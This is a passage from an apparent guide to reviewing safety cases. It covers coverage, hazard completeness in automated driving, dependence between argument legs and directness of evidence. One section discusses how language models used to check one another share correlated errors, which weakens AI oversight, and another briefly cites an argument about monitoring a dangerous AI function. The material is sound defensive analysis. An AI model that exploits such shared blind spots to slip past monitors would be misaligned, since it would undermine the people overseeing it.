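This is about 2%, or one demand in fifty, and nearly all of it comes from the three untested modes. If the team runs many thousands more tests in the seven modes, until it can claim only one failure in 100,000 demands there, the overall bound is still about 2%. If it instead runs 59 representative demands in the untested modes and sees no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that the function fails on at most 5% of demands in those modes, which lowers the overall bound to about 0.11%.

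The function may work as well in the untested modes, perhaps because all ten modes run the same code. But the author has to state and support that further claim.

The size of the gap also depends on how the author measures it. Coverage is 70% by number of modes and 98% by hours, and both figures may misrepresent the risk. If the three uncovered modes are for emergencies, they might take up 2% of the time but receive 20% of the demands, and the worst-case bound would then be about 20%. A reviewer who reads that an argument has 98% coverage should ask what the other 2% contains.

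### Narrowing the claim until the evidence covers it

The author could also close the coverage gap without more testing, by claiming only that the function is safe in the seven tested modes. SCSC's GSN standard recommends a similar approach when authors run out of evidence. They should reword the lowest claim, perhaps by setting tighter bounds on it, and then work back up the argument, revising every higher claim that depended on it. An author who does this properly ends up with a weaker top claim, which the approver can then accept or reject.

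The argument that a system is "safe on Tuesdays" may have perfect coverage, even though it fails on GSN's "definition" attribute. Reviewers therefore have to judge coverage against the decision the case supports as well as the wording of the top claim. Restricting the function to seven modes is reasonable if something prevents operators from selecting the other three, and the case then needs evidence that this lockout works. If operators can still select them, the restriction simplifies the argument but doesn't improve safety.

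Authors often narrow a claim in the context attached to it, where readers may overlook the change. For example, the context for the press's top claim describes how the press is operated. If that description mentions only trained operators, the argument does not cover a temporary worker on a first shift. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) asks authors to define the scope of a case clearly and to state the limits of its validity. A reviewer can compare those limits with how people will use the system.

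Developers of automated vehicles set these limits through an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to make a car safer, but fog can form in the middle of a journey, so the case has to cover what the car does when it reaches the edge of its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives a worked GSN argument for this situation.

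Regulators do not always tie the standard of safety to the ODD. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares two regulations that both use human driving as the baseline. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 makes the criteria for acceptable risk specific to the system's ODD, but UN Regulation 157 does not. This matters because people crash less often per kilometre on motorways than on other roads. A car that drives itself only on motorways could crash less often per kilometre than people do across all roads, but more often than people do on motorways.

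### Hazards that nobody has thought of

A press stays in one place and does one job, so a careful team can hope to list most of what could go wrong with it. Developers of automated cars have a much harder task. ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this approach implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. But an automated car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for instance if its software fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard.

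A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the most difficult. Developers have to look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to a hazardous event. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that an obstacle may cause a hazard only when other obstacles are in particular places. There are too many such combinations for people to write a comprehensive set by hand, so the framework uses AI to generate them.

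ISO 21448 also allows for the developers' list of hazardous scenarios being incomplete. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets them, and plan how to monitor the vehicles in use. They therefore claim that whatever is missing from the list adds little risk. This is easier to support than a claim that the list is complete, because random testing and ordinary driving can both reveal scenarios that nobody had thought of.

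UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and provides long lists of topics to consider. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards setting outcomes without dictating how developers achieve them. Such lists are a good way to avoid forgetting familiar hazards, but they cannot include hazards that nobody in the industry has met.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues suggest assessing completeness by asking first whether the ODD is valid and complete, and then whether the hazard analysis covers the system's intended behaviour within it. For the hazard analysis, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) pairs traffic scenarios with vehicle behaviours and assesses each pair. This would help a team notice that hard braking, which is safe on an empty road, is dangerous with a lorry close behind. But the method can only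 pair scenarios and behaviours that somebody has already listed.

Developers can also measure how well a set of test scenarios covers the ODD, but a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the scenarios are complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) tested its measures on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from HighD, a dataset of German motorway traffic recordings. Coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions, but the paper left measuring the completeness of the driving data and scenarios to future research. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, found a similar limit in methods that group scenarios by their features, where coverage depends on whether the chosen features are complete. For example, if no feature records whether the road is wet, a database containing only dry-weather driving can score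 100%.

An incomplete list also distorts risk estimates. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in each scenario by its severity and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds up the results for all scenarios in the ODD. An unlisted scenario adds nothing to the total, which makes the estimate too optimistic, whereas the ten-mode calculation was too pessimistic because it counted untested modes as certain to fail. A risk estimate based on a list of scenarios therefore needs a separate allowance for whatever the list leaves out.

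### Estimating what has not been seen

Statisticians have a way to estimate part of that allowance. Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the "missing mass", which is the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared in a sample:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

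Suppose a fleet of cars records 100,000 scenarios, and 50 kinds of scenario appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scenario will be of a new kind is 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000. The method is attractive for unknown hazards because nobody has to know or guess what the missing kinds are.

The estimate has sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error with n observations is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 100,000 observations, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.25 percentage points, which is five times the estimate. The error in this example is probably much smaller, because so few kinds appeared only once.

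The assumptions behind the method are a bigger problem. The observations must be independent and come from the same conditions as the future events. If the fleet collected its data in a desert, the estimate does not apply to snow. The estimate also depends on how scenarios are sorted into categories. With ten broad categories that each contain thousands of scenarios, no category appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, however strange some of those scenarios were. If the categories are so fine that every scenario is unique, the estimate is 100%. The method also estimates only how often something new will happen, not how dangerous it will be.

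*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses part of the problem by extending the Good-Turing idea to conditions that a machine learning system has met too rarely, as well as those it has never met. This suits a safety claim better, because one uneventful encounter with a cyclist at night is poor evidence that a car copes with cyclists at night.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs before it is likely to contain every category more common than a chosen frequency. To have a 95% chance of seeing one particular category that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, developers need about 30,000 independent scenarios, and they need more to be confident of seeing every category at least that common. The method gives no assurance about rarer categories. This omission can be serious, because a thousand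 categories that each occur once in a million scenarios would together occur once in a thousand.

Simulation lets developers collect far more observations, but only of things the simulator can produce. *STADS* (2018) studies a similar limit in fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. After a run with no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered, but only for errors within the fuzzer's search space. If a driving simulator cannot represent ice on a camera lens, another million simulated kilometres will provide no evidence about how the car handles it.

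These estimates are therefore more useful for criticising a case than for completing one. If new kinds of scenario keep turning up, the list is unfinished. If they stop, the list may be nearly complete for the categories and conditions used, but someone still has to argue that those are the right ones.

### How developers argue for completeness

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has never relied on ISO 21448 (SOTIF) alone. Waymo (2020) described its safety analyses as "consistent with, but not dependent on, SOTIF principles" and used its own combination of methods. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a later version of this approach, in which Waymo sets acceptance criteria and argues that they are complete by defining the minimum dimensions of interest. Waymo uses a separate Case Credibility Assessment to judge whether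 the resulting case is reasonable and trustworthy.

Arguing that a set of criteria is complete has an advantage over arguing that a hazard list is complete. A limit on serious injuries from all causes, for example, also covers causes that nobody predicted. But developers can measure serious injuries only once vehicles are on the road. Before that, they have to rely on predictions, which can be wrong if there is a hazard they don't know about.

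Other researchers look for a standard way to divide up the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that existing templates have no universal scheme for this, and that the range of driving conditions is too large to cover exhaustively. One scheme it considers is 5M1E, a manufacturing checklist with the headings man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. Almost any hazard fits under one of these headings, so the scheme can look complete from the start, even if nobody has thought of a specific hazard such as black ice, which belongs under "environment".

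### If completeness cannot be proved

A critic can correctly object that no amount of this work proves that a list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues include "Impossible to identify all hazardous events" among the defeaters of their own templates, and accept that completeness is difficult to claim with absolute assurance except in trivial cases.

They reply that developers should show they have used all reasonable means to find the hazards, including simulation and a broad range of experts. This is a fair standard for judging the developers' conduct, but meeting it is only indirect evidence that their list of hazards is complete. The team's past record would be better evidence. If the same team analysed an earlier press, a reviewer could check how many of that press's later accidents the team had predicted.

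Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording what remains as a residual doubt. In their example, engineers have good reason to think a system only needs to tolerate two faults, but three might occur. Recording the doubt works well here because the engineers can describe the three-fault case and judge how likely it is. This is much harder for a hazard nobody has imagined, so developers of automated cars try to estimate the total risk from unknown scenarios instead.

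Developers can also limit the initial deployment, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues often suggest, and learn from experience. The *Assurance Case Guidance* says that a case should change in response to what is learned from use. However, this exposes the first users to any hazards the analysis missed. That may be acceptable if those hazards are likely to cause near misses first, but not if the first sign of trouble could be a death.

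The most convincing reply is to design the system so that less depends on the list. Suppose the factory puts a strong fence round the press, with a gate that stays locked until the machine has stopped and its hydraulic pressure has dropped. The fence protects people outside it from the belts, the burst hose and many other causes that nobody has listed. The author still has to claim that a list is complete, but the list is much shorter. It mostly covers the ways a person could be inside the fence while the press is running, or something could get out through it. Safety monitors do a similar job in autonomous systems by checking whether the system's behaviour stays within set bounds, whatever the cause of a problem. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warn that a monitor may miss an error that stays within those bounds.

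A reviewer who says only that the hazard list might be incomplete has not raised a defeater. The reviewer would help the author much more by naming a missing hazard, or by giving a reason to think the search would have missed one, such as that nobody on the hazard analysis team had ever changed a drive belt.

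## Dependence: whether separate lines of support can be wrong together

Managers who doubt that their factory's list of hazards is complete can hire a second team to draw up another. This helps if the second team notices hazards the first one missed. But if nobody on either team has ever changed a drive belt, both may overlook the same danger, and their agreement will make the list look more reliable than it is.

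Lines of support are dependent to the degree that they share assumptions, models, tools or people, and dependent lines can be wrong together. Dependence matters most for argument legs, each of which addresses the whole claim, because authors usually add a second leg to guard against an error in the first.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) discusses a shared flawed model. The same problem could easily arise in the press argument, where a fault tree analysis and a set of tests both support the claim that the press cannot close unintentionally. Suppose the analyst and the tester both used a description of the control system that wrongly states that the hydraulic valve shuts when the power fails. The analyst therefore leaves power failure out of the fault tree, and the tester sees no need to test it. They both reach the wrong conclusion even though their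 work is competent.

### Dependent components and dependent arguments

Engineers have long faced a similar problem in hardware. Suppose the press has two valves, either of which can stop the plunger, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. But dirty oil could jam both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, is to assume that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from shared causes. If that share is 5%, both valves fail on about one demand in 20,000, or fifty times as often as they would if they failed independently.

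Dependence between arguments concerns what people believe about the valves, rather than the valves themselves. The two valves could have nothing in common, yet both arguments about them could rely on the same mistaken drawing. Or dirty oil could jam both valves, and two sound analyses could correctly predict how often this will happen. Both problems can arise when an analyst multiplies the valves' failure rates together, because this assumes that the valves fail independently. If they don't, anyone else who makes the same assumption will make the same error.

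Rob Weaver's doctoral thesis, *The Safety of Software* (2003), distinguishes two ways in which items of evidence can be independent. They are conceptually independent if they rest on different underlying theories, as a mathematical proof and a statistical test do. They are mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory with a different tool or team, as when two analysts draw separate fault trees. A second fault tree can reveal a mistake in the first. But an ordinary fault tree does not show how long anything takes, so both analysts would probably miss that the press's belts stop slowly, which a timed test would reveal.

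Conceptual independence usually gives better protection, but not complete protection, because a proof and a test can still rely on the same written requirements. Using different people also has limits. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked one another's work for more than a century and still overstated the accuracy of their figures.

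### What a second leg is worth

Suppose each of two legs is wrong 5% of the time. If they are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

Now suppose both legs rely on one assumption, which is false 2% of the time and ruins both when it is. Each leg is still wrong 5% of the time overall, so when the assumption is true, each must be wrong about 3.06% of the time for reasons of its own. The chance that both are wrong is:

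0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.0209

The chance that both legs are wrong is about 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent legs. The second leg still helps, since it cuts the chance of error from 5% to 2.1%. But a third leg that relies on the same assumption would only cut it to 2.0%, and no number of such legs could bring it below 2%. Checking the assumption would help much more. If the engineers can reduce the chance that it is false to 0.2%, the original two legs are both wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

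Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the doubts when legs are independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5%. If the legs are not independent, it could be as high as 5%, because the static analysis might only repeat what the tests already established. The range is wider for weak legs. Two legs that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if independent, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%.

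Independence is therefore a claim that needs its own support. Bloomfield and Rushby put it in a sideclaim and multiply the combined confidence by their confidence in that sideclaim. If they are only 90% confident that the testing and static analysis are diverse enough, their overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is less than the 95% that testing provided alone. The 89.5% is a safe lower bound but a poor estimate, because testing would still support the claim even if the static analysis added nothing. Giving the claim 99.5% confidence if the two are diverse enough, and 95% if they are not, produces an overall figure of about 99%.

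### Why linked premises behave differently

If a conclusion needs every one of its premises, the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises, whether or not the premises are independent. With ten premises at 99% confidence each, confidence in the conclusion is at least 90%.

If the step is deductive, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' individual chances of being false. With ten premises each held at 99% confidence, confidence in all of them is therefore at least 90%. It is exactly 90% if no two premises are ever wrong at once, 90.4% if they are independent, and 99% if they are always wrong together, because the errors then fall on the same occasions. Shared error makes a second leg nearly worthless, but it does not weaken this bound.

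The guarantee requires the step from premises to conclusion to be deductive. If there is a 3% chance that the conclusion is false even though all ten premises are true, that 3% must be added to the total doubt, and the guaranteed confidence falls to 87%.

Bloomfield and Rushby used this sum in their earlier work but no longer recommend it for general use. In a large argument it soon provides no guarantee, since a hundred premises at 99% confidence have a total doubt of 100%. It also doesn't reflect the argument's structure, so it leaves out the added support from argument legs that back each other up. They still consider it appropriate for some steps, such as an argument by Barrett and colleagues that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. That requires a monitoring team to detect new attacks within a day and a revision protocol to work after that, so neither can make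 up for a failure of the other.

### Doubt about the assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood gave the first formal treatment of argument legs in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003, revised 2004). They had noticed that several standards recommended diverse arguments, although no theory showed how much confidence these added. In practice, the degree of diversity varied widely. Some safety cases combined a proof with statistical testing. The case for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station combined evidence about how the developers had worked with a direct evaluation of the finished software. In other cases, the legs differed only in that two teams had looked at the same evidence without talking to each other.

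Bloomfield and Littlewood separate doubt that remains after testing from doubt about the assumptions behind the tests. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided the test demands represent those it will meet in service. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, and treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their total doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More testing of the same kind can never bring this total below 1%, because it doesn't reduce their doubt about the assumption.

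A second leg can help with this if it relies on a different assumption. In one of their examples, each leg would leave 10% doubt even if its assumption were true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg then gives 81% confidence. What two legs give depends on how often both assumptions are false:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
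| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

The figures go no higher than 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood conservatively assume that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. They call it perhaps unrealistically optimistic to treat the claim as certain when both legs are sound. Doing so would give 97.2% if the legs' assumptions were independent.

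They also combine a proof that the software contains no faults with a statistical test. If the doubts are again 10% and the assumptions are independent, the proof alone gives 90% confidence, the test alone 81%, and the two together 98.1%. But if the test's assumption is false whenever the proof's is, the two together give only 90%, the same as the proof alone.

Evidence can also create dependence. A single failure in testing would refute the claim that the software has no faults, and so invalidate the proof leg. The testing leg could remain valid, because one failure in 6,636 demands still supports the original claim at 99% confidence.

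Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind two legs are ever likely to be independent. If engineers discover that their test demands were unrealistic, they have reason to think they misunderstand the system generally, and so to doubt the specification used in the proof. An author could try to choose legs with opposite weaknesses, so that the assumptions fail together less often than they would by chance. But this probably means assuming less in each leg, so the author would need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

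### How good news can lower confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled the effect of adding a second leg, or line of support, to a safety argument. They found that the second leg can reduce confidence in the claim, even when it succeeds completely and would have increased confidence if presented alone. By contrast, a system that needs only one of its two components to work is at least as reliable as the better component.

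They studied a claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, supported by testing and by formal verification, a mathematical check that the program meets its specification. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. These quantities include the system's true failure rate, whether the specification is correct, and whether the test oracle is correct. Testers use the oracle to decide if an output is right. They often derive it from the specification, so an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

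This shared doubt has a large effect. In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system passes both the verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

With less extreme figures, the second leg usually reduces the doubt, but by less than multiplying the two legs' doubts would. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying would give 1.4%. In another, verification alone leaves 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%.

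The surprising results are easiest to understand with testing alone. In one example, an expert begins 99.6% confident that the claim is true. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. The expert had expected a good but imperfect system. If the specification is correct, the probabilities in the example imply an average of about seven failures in that many tests. Finding none could mean that the system is better than expected or that the oracle is missing failures, so the expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. A bad oracle suggests a bad specification, and a system built to a bad specification is probably unreliable.

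The example with two legs works in a similar way:

1. The expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. The expert is almost sure that the specification and oracle are correct, but believes that if one is wrong, the other almost certainly is too.
2. The system passes 10,006 tests. Confidence in the claim rises to 99.96%. Doubt about the oracle also rises slightly, from 0.033% to 0.043%, and doubt about the specification rises with it.
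3. The system then passes verification. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program will pass against a wrong specification. Against a correct one, almost no program with a fault will pass, and the expert had thought there was only about a 1% chance of a program that never fails. A pass is therefore much easier to explain if the specification is wrong, and doubt about it jumps from 0.042% to 3.7%.
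4. If the specification is wrong, the system is likely to be unreliable and the oracle is probably wrong too, so the 10,006 successful tests no longer count for much. Confidence in the claim falls to 96.7%.

Verification alone would have raised confidence from 80% to 96.6%, so it was good evidence until testing had raised confidence above that level. Littlewood and Wright searched their model for the reverse case, where successful testing lowers confidence after successful verification, and found none. They did find a case where 19,921 successful tests added less than 0.01 percentage points to confidence.

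They do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and they acknowledge that some values in the two-leg example look unrealistic. The assumption that a wrong specification or oracle lets everything pass also exaggerates the effect, since a real oracle with one error would probably still catch a crash. But the reasoning is sound, and a careful reviewer would informally reason the same way and want the testing itself checked when results look too good. The testers could plant known faults in a copy of the program and see whether the oracle detects them. If it does, a faulty oracle becomes a much less likely explanation for a long run without failures.

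### Twenty-seven versions of one program

These models show what dependence would do, but not how much of it there is. The best-known evidence comes from programs rather than arguments. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The system is as reliable as promised only if the versions rarely fail together.

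John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

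Individually, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with high statistical confidence.

*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes. Others had made apparently unrelated mistakes that still caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were awkward special cases for several parts of the program. A reviewer who looks only for a shared source can miss such failures, since people can fail together without copying from one another.

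Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both versions fail on a given input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is:

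chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 98% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the other 2% causes half of all programmers' versions to fail. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two versions fail together on 0.5% of inputs, which is fifty times the 0.01% given by multiplying their failure rates, even though the programmers worked independently. The same may happen with two safety analysts if both are likely to find the same parts of a system hard to understand.

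Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programmers who use different methods. If what is hard with one method is easy with the other, two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Deliberately choosing different methods is therefore more promising than hoping that separate teams will differ.

Supporters of N-version programming, including its pioneer Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the experiment had not followed a proper N-version development process. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption of independence and had not claimed that using several versions was useless. The objection is a good reason not to apply the factor of ten to professional software, but it is not evidence that professionally developed versions fail independently, which anyone who multiplies their failure rates needs. Littlewood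 (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, says that claims of independence between versions "are not believable".

### When the separate checks are language models

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another's work, or ask several models the same question and trust the answer they agree on. Both methods have the form of an argument with several legs, so their value depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

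Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed, so using a second model from another company only partly solves the problem.

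Correlated errors can make agreement between two models a weaker check, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, and each picks a wrong answer at random, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they are both wrong on 5% of all questions, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 3.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

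In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. Both papers studied models that are now well behind the best, so a safety case should include a measurement of how often the particular models it relies on make the same mistakes on the relevant task. One way to do this is to give both models material with planted errors and count the errors that both miss.

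### Finding what two legs share

A reviewer can rarely calculate the dependence between two legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning values to the quantities in their formulas a "huge difficulty". But a reviewer can trace each leg back to its sources and write down what they have in common. For the two legs about unintentional closing of the press, the result might look like this:

| Source | Fault tree analysis | Tests |
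|---|---|---|
| Description of the controls | Issue 3 | Issue 3 |
| List of hazards | Factory hazard log | Factory hazard log |
| Method | Reasoning from the design | Running the press |
| People | The maker's control engineer | An outside test firm |
| Software version | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The differences in method and people protect against a slip by the engineer or a faulty measurement, but the first two rows are a problem. For each shared item, the reviewer should ask what single error in it would ruin both legs. For example, both would fail if Issue 3 were wrong about what the valve does in a power cut. The matching software versions are harmless if the factory will run version 2.1, since both legs then concern the right program.

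Deleting one leg at a time, a natural way to test robustness, would not reveal this dependence. If the reviewer removed either the fault tree or the tests, the other would still appear to support the claim. The reviewer has to remove the shared source instead and see what support is left.

Some dependence doesn't show in the documents, as the 27 programs showed. Bloomfield and Littlewood's reasoning about assumptions suggests asking the author whether learning that the assumption behind one leg was false would make them trust the other leg less. An author who says yes has admitted that the legs are dependent, even if nobody can name what they share. The reviewer can also ask which parts of the system both teams found hardest, since that is where both are most likely to have made mistakes.

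Once the reviewer has found a serious shared source, the author can check it directly, replace it in one of the legs, or stop claiming extra confidence from having two legs. For the press, checking is by far the easiest option, because an engineer can cut the power and watch the valve.

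## Directness: how closely the evidence bears on what is claimed

Evidence is more direct when there are fewer and more secure steps between what people observed and the claim it supports. An engineer who cuts the power to the press and watches the hydraulic valve is observing what the argument makes a claim about. Most evidence in a safety case is less direct. Somebody measured a related quantity, or checked that the developers worked in an approved way, and the author has to argue from that to the claim.

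### A brake measurement that misses the point

Suppose the factory fits a brake to the press's flywheel, and the author claims that the belts stop within one second of anyone opening the safety cage. The evidence is the brake's measured holding torque, the twisting force it can resist before it slips.

The measurement is relevant because the technician tested the brake that is now on this press. A record made before the factory changed the brake linings might not be relevant, just as tests of an earlier version of a program may have no bearing on the current one. The measurement is trustworthy because the technician was competent and used a calibrated tool, and a colleague checked the readings. Its coverage is good because the technician measured the brake hot and cold, with new linings and worn ones.

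But nobody watched a moving belt stop. The flywheel has a moment of inertia of 15 kg m² and turns at 30 radians a second, so a torque of 600 newton metres should stop it in 15 × 30 ÷ 600 = 0.75 seconds. Brakes usually grip less well when sliding than when holding still. If the torque is 30% lower while the flywheel is turning, stopping takes 1.07 seconds, and the claim is false even though every reading was correct.

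Naming the right fault matters because each has a different remedy. Repeating the measurement with a better tool would fix untrustworthy evidence, and measuring in more conditions would fix gaps in coverage, but neither would help here. The author has to either time the belts or make the calculation secure by finding out how well the brake grips when it slides.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves the trustworthiness of evidence to an audit, and compares trustworthiness with the legal idea of integrity. A court may exclude forensic evidence if nobody can vouch for how investigators collected and analysed it. For evidence from software tools, the group cites DO-178C, which distinguishes tools whose output becomes part of the product from tools that only assist development. An error in the first kind can put a fault into the product, whereas an error in a testing tool can only cause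 testers to miss an existing fault.

### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

Engineers have argued for decades about process evidence, which records how developers worked, such as which standard they followed, who reviewed the code and how they controlled changes. The press argument relies on process evidence when it cites compliance with IEC 61508. The working group regards such evidence as indirect when the claim is about a particular product.

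Engineers still use indirect evidence, such as records of the development process, partly because testing cannot show that a system meets the most demanding safety targets. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need about 4.6 billion hours of realistic testing without a failure, which is more than 500,000 years on one machine. Airliner software developed under DO-178C, which consists largely of process objectives, has a good record. That record is respectable evidence that something in the process works, although we cannot tell from it which objectives matter.

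The opposing view is that a record of good practice describes the developers rather than the product that the claim is about. In *A direct path to dependable software*, Jackson (2010) objects that most approaches base the case for dependability on how closely developers followed practices that people believe to be effective. He wants developers to produce direct evidence that the software does what they claim. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives this view some support. All 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests, so a buyer could not have used those results to distinguish the programs that never failed in a million runs from those that failed at least once in every thousand.

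Jackson drew heavily on *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by a committee of the US National Research Council. It proposes that developers make an explicit case for dependability, clear enough for independent parties to evaluate for no more than a tenth of the cost of writing it. The committee valued good practices such as systematic configuration management and automated regression testing, but called them "no silver bullet". In its view, testing alone is usually insufficient, so a case should combine testing with analysis, and will inevitably appeal to the development process as well.

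That last concession is justified because testing can miss faults that a coding rule would prevent. Suppose the press's control program reads a memory location before writing anything to it. On the test bench the location contains zero, and the program passes every test. In the factory it contains something else, and the brake comes on late. A coding rule against reading unset memory, enforced by a tool, prevents this fault whatever the testers try. Testers also need some assurance that the factory will install the program they tested, which the developers' version control provides.

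The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 favours direct evidence about the product over evidence about the process used to develop it. This is a sensible default, but the type of evidence alone doesn't determine how much a particular item is worth. A reviewer may reasonably trust a thorough audit of how the developers found and removed faults more than a hurried test of three easy cases, even though the test is product evidence.

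Directness also depends on the claim. A version-control log is close to direct evidence that the factory is running the tested program, but very indirect evidence that the program is safe. Much of the dispute would go away if authors used process records to support claims about process, and argued separately for any conclusions about the product. The remaining disagreement is about that second step, and so far nobody has much data on it.

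### Weighing evidence by likelihood ratio

A reviewer can make the cost of indirectness more precise by asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The working group's example of irrelevant evidence, "The system is safe because the sky is blue", has a ratio of exactly 1.

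Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident in the claim that the belts stop within a second. The evidence might be that the press's maker followed the development standard. The reviewer puts the chance of this at 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, since plenty of careful companies make a brake that is slightly too weak. The evidence might instead be that engineers opened the cage repeatedly and timed the belts, which always stopped within the second. The reviewer puts the chance of that result at 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false.

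| Evidence | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker followed the standard | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The timed belts always stopped within a second | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 91% |

The figures in the first column of probabilities are almost the same. Nearly all the difference comes from how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false, which is the figure an author looking for support is least likely to consider.

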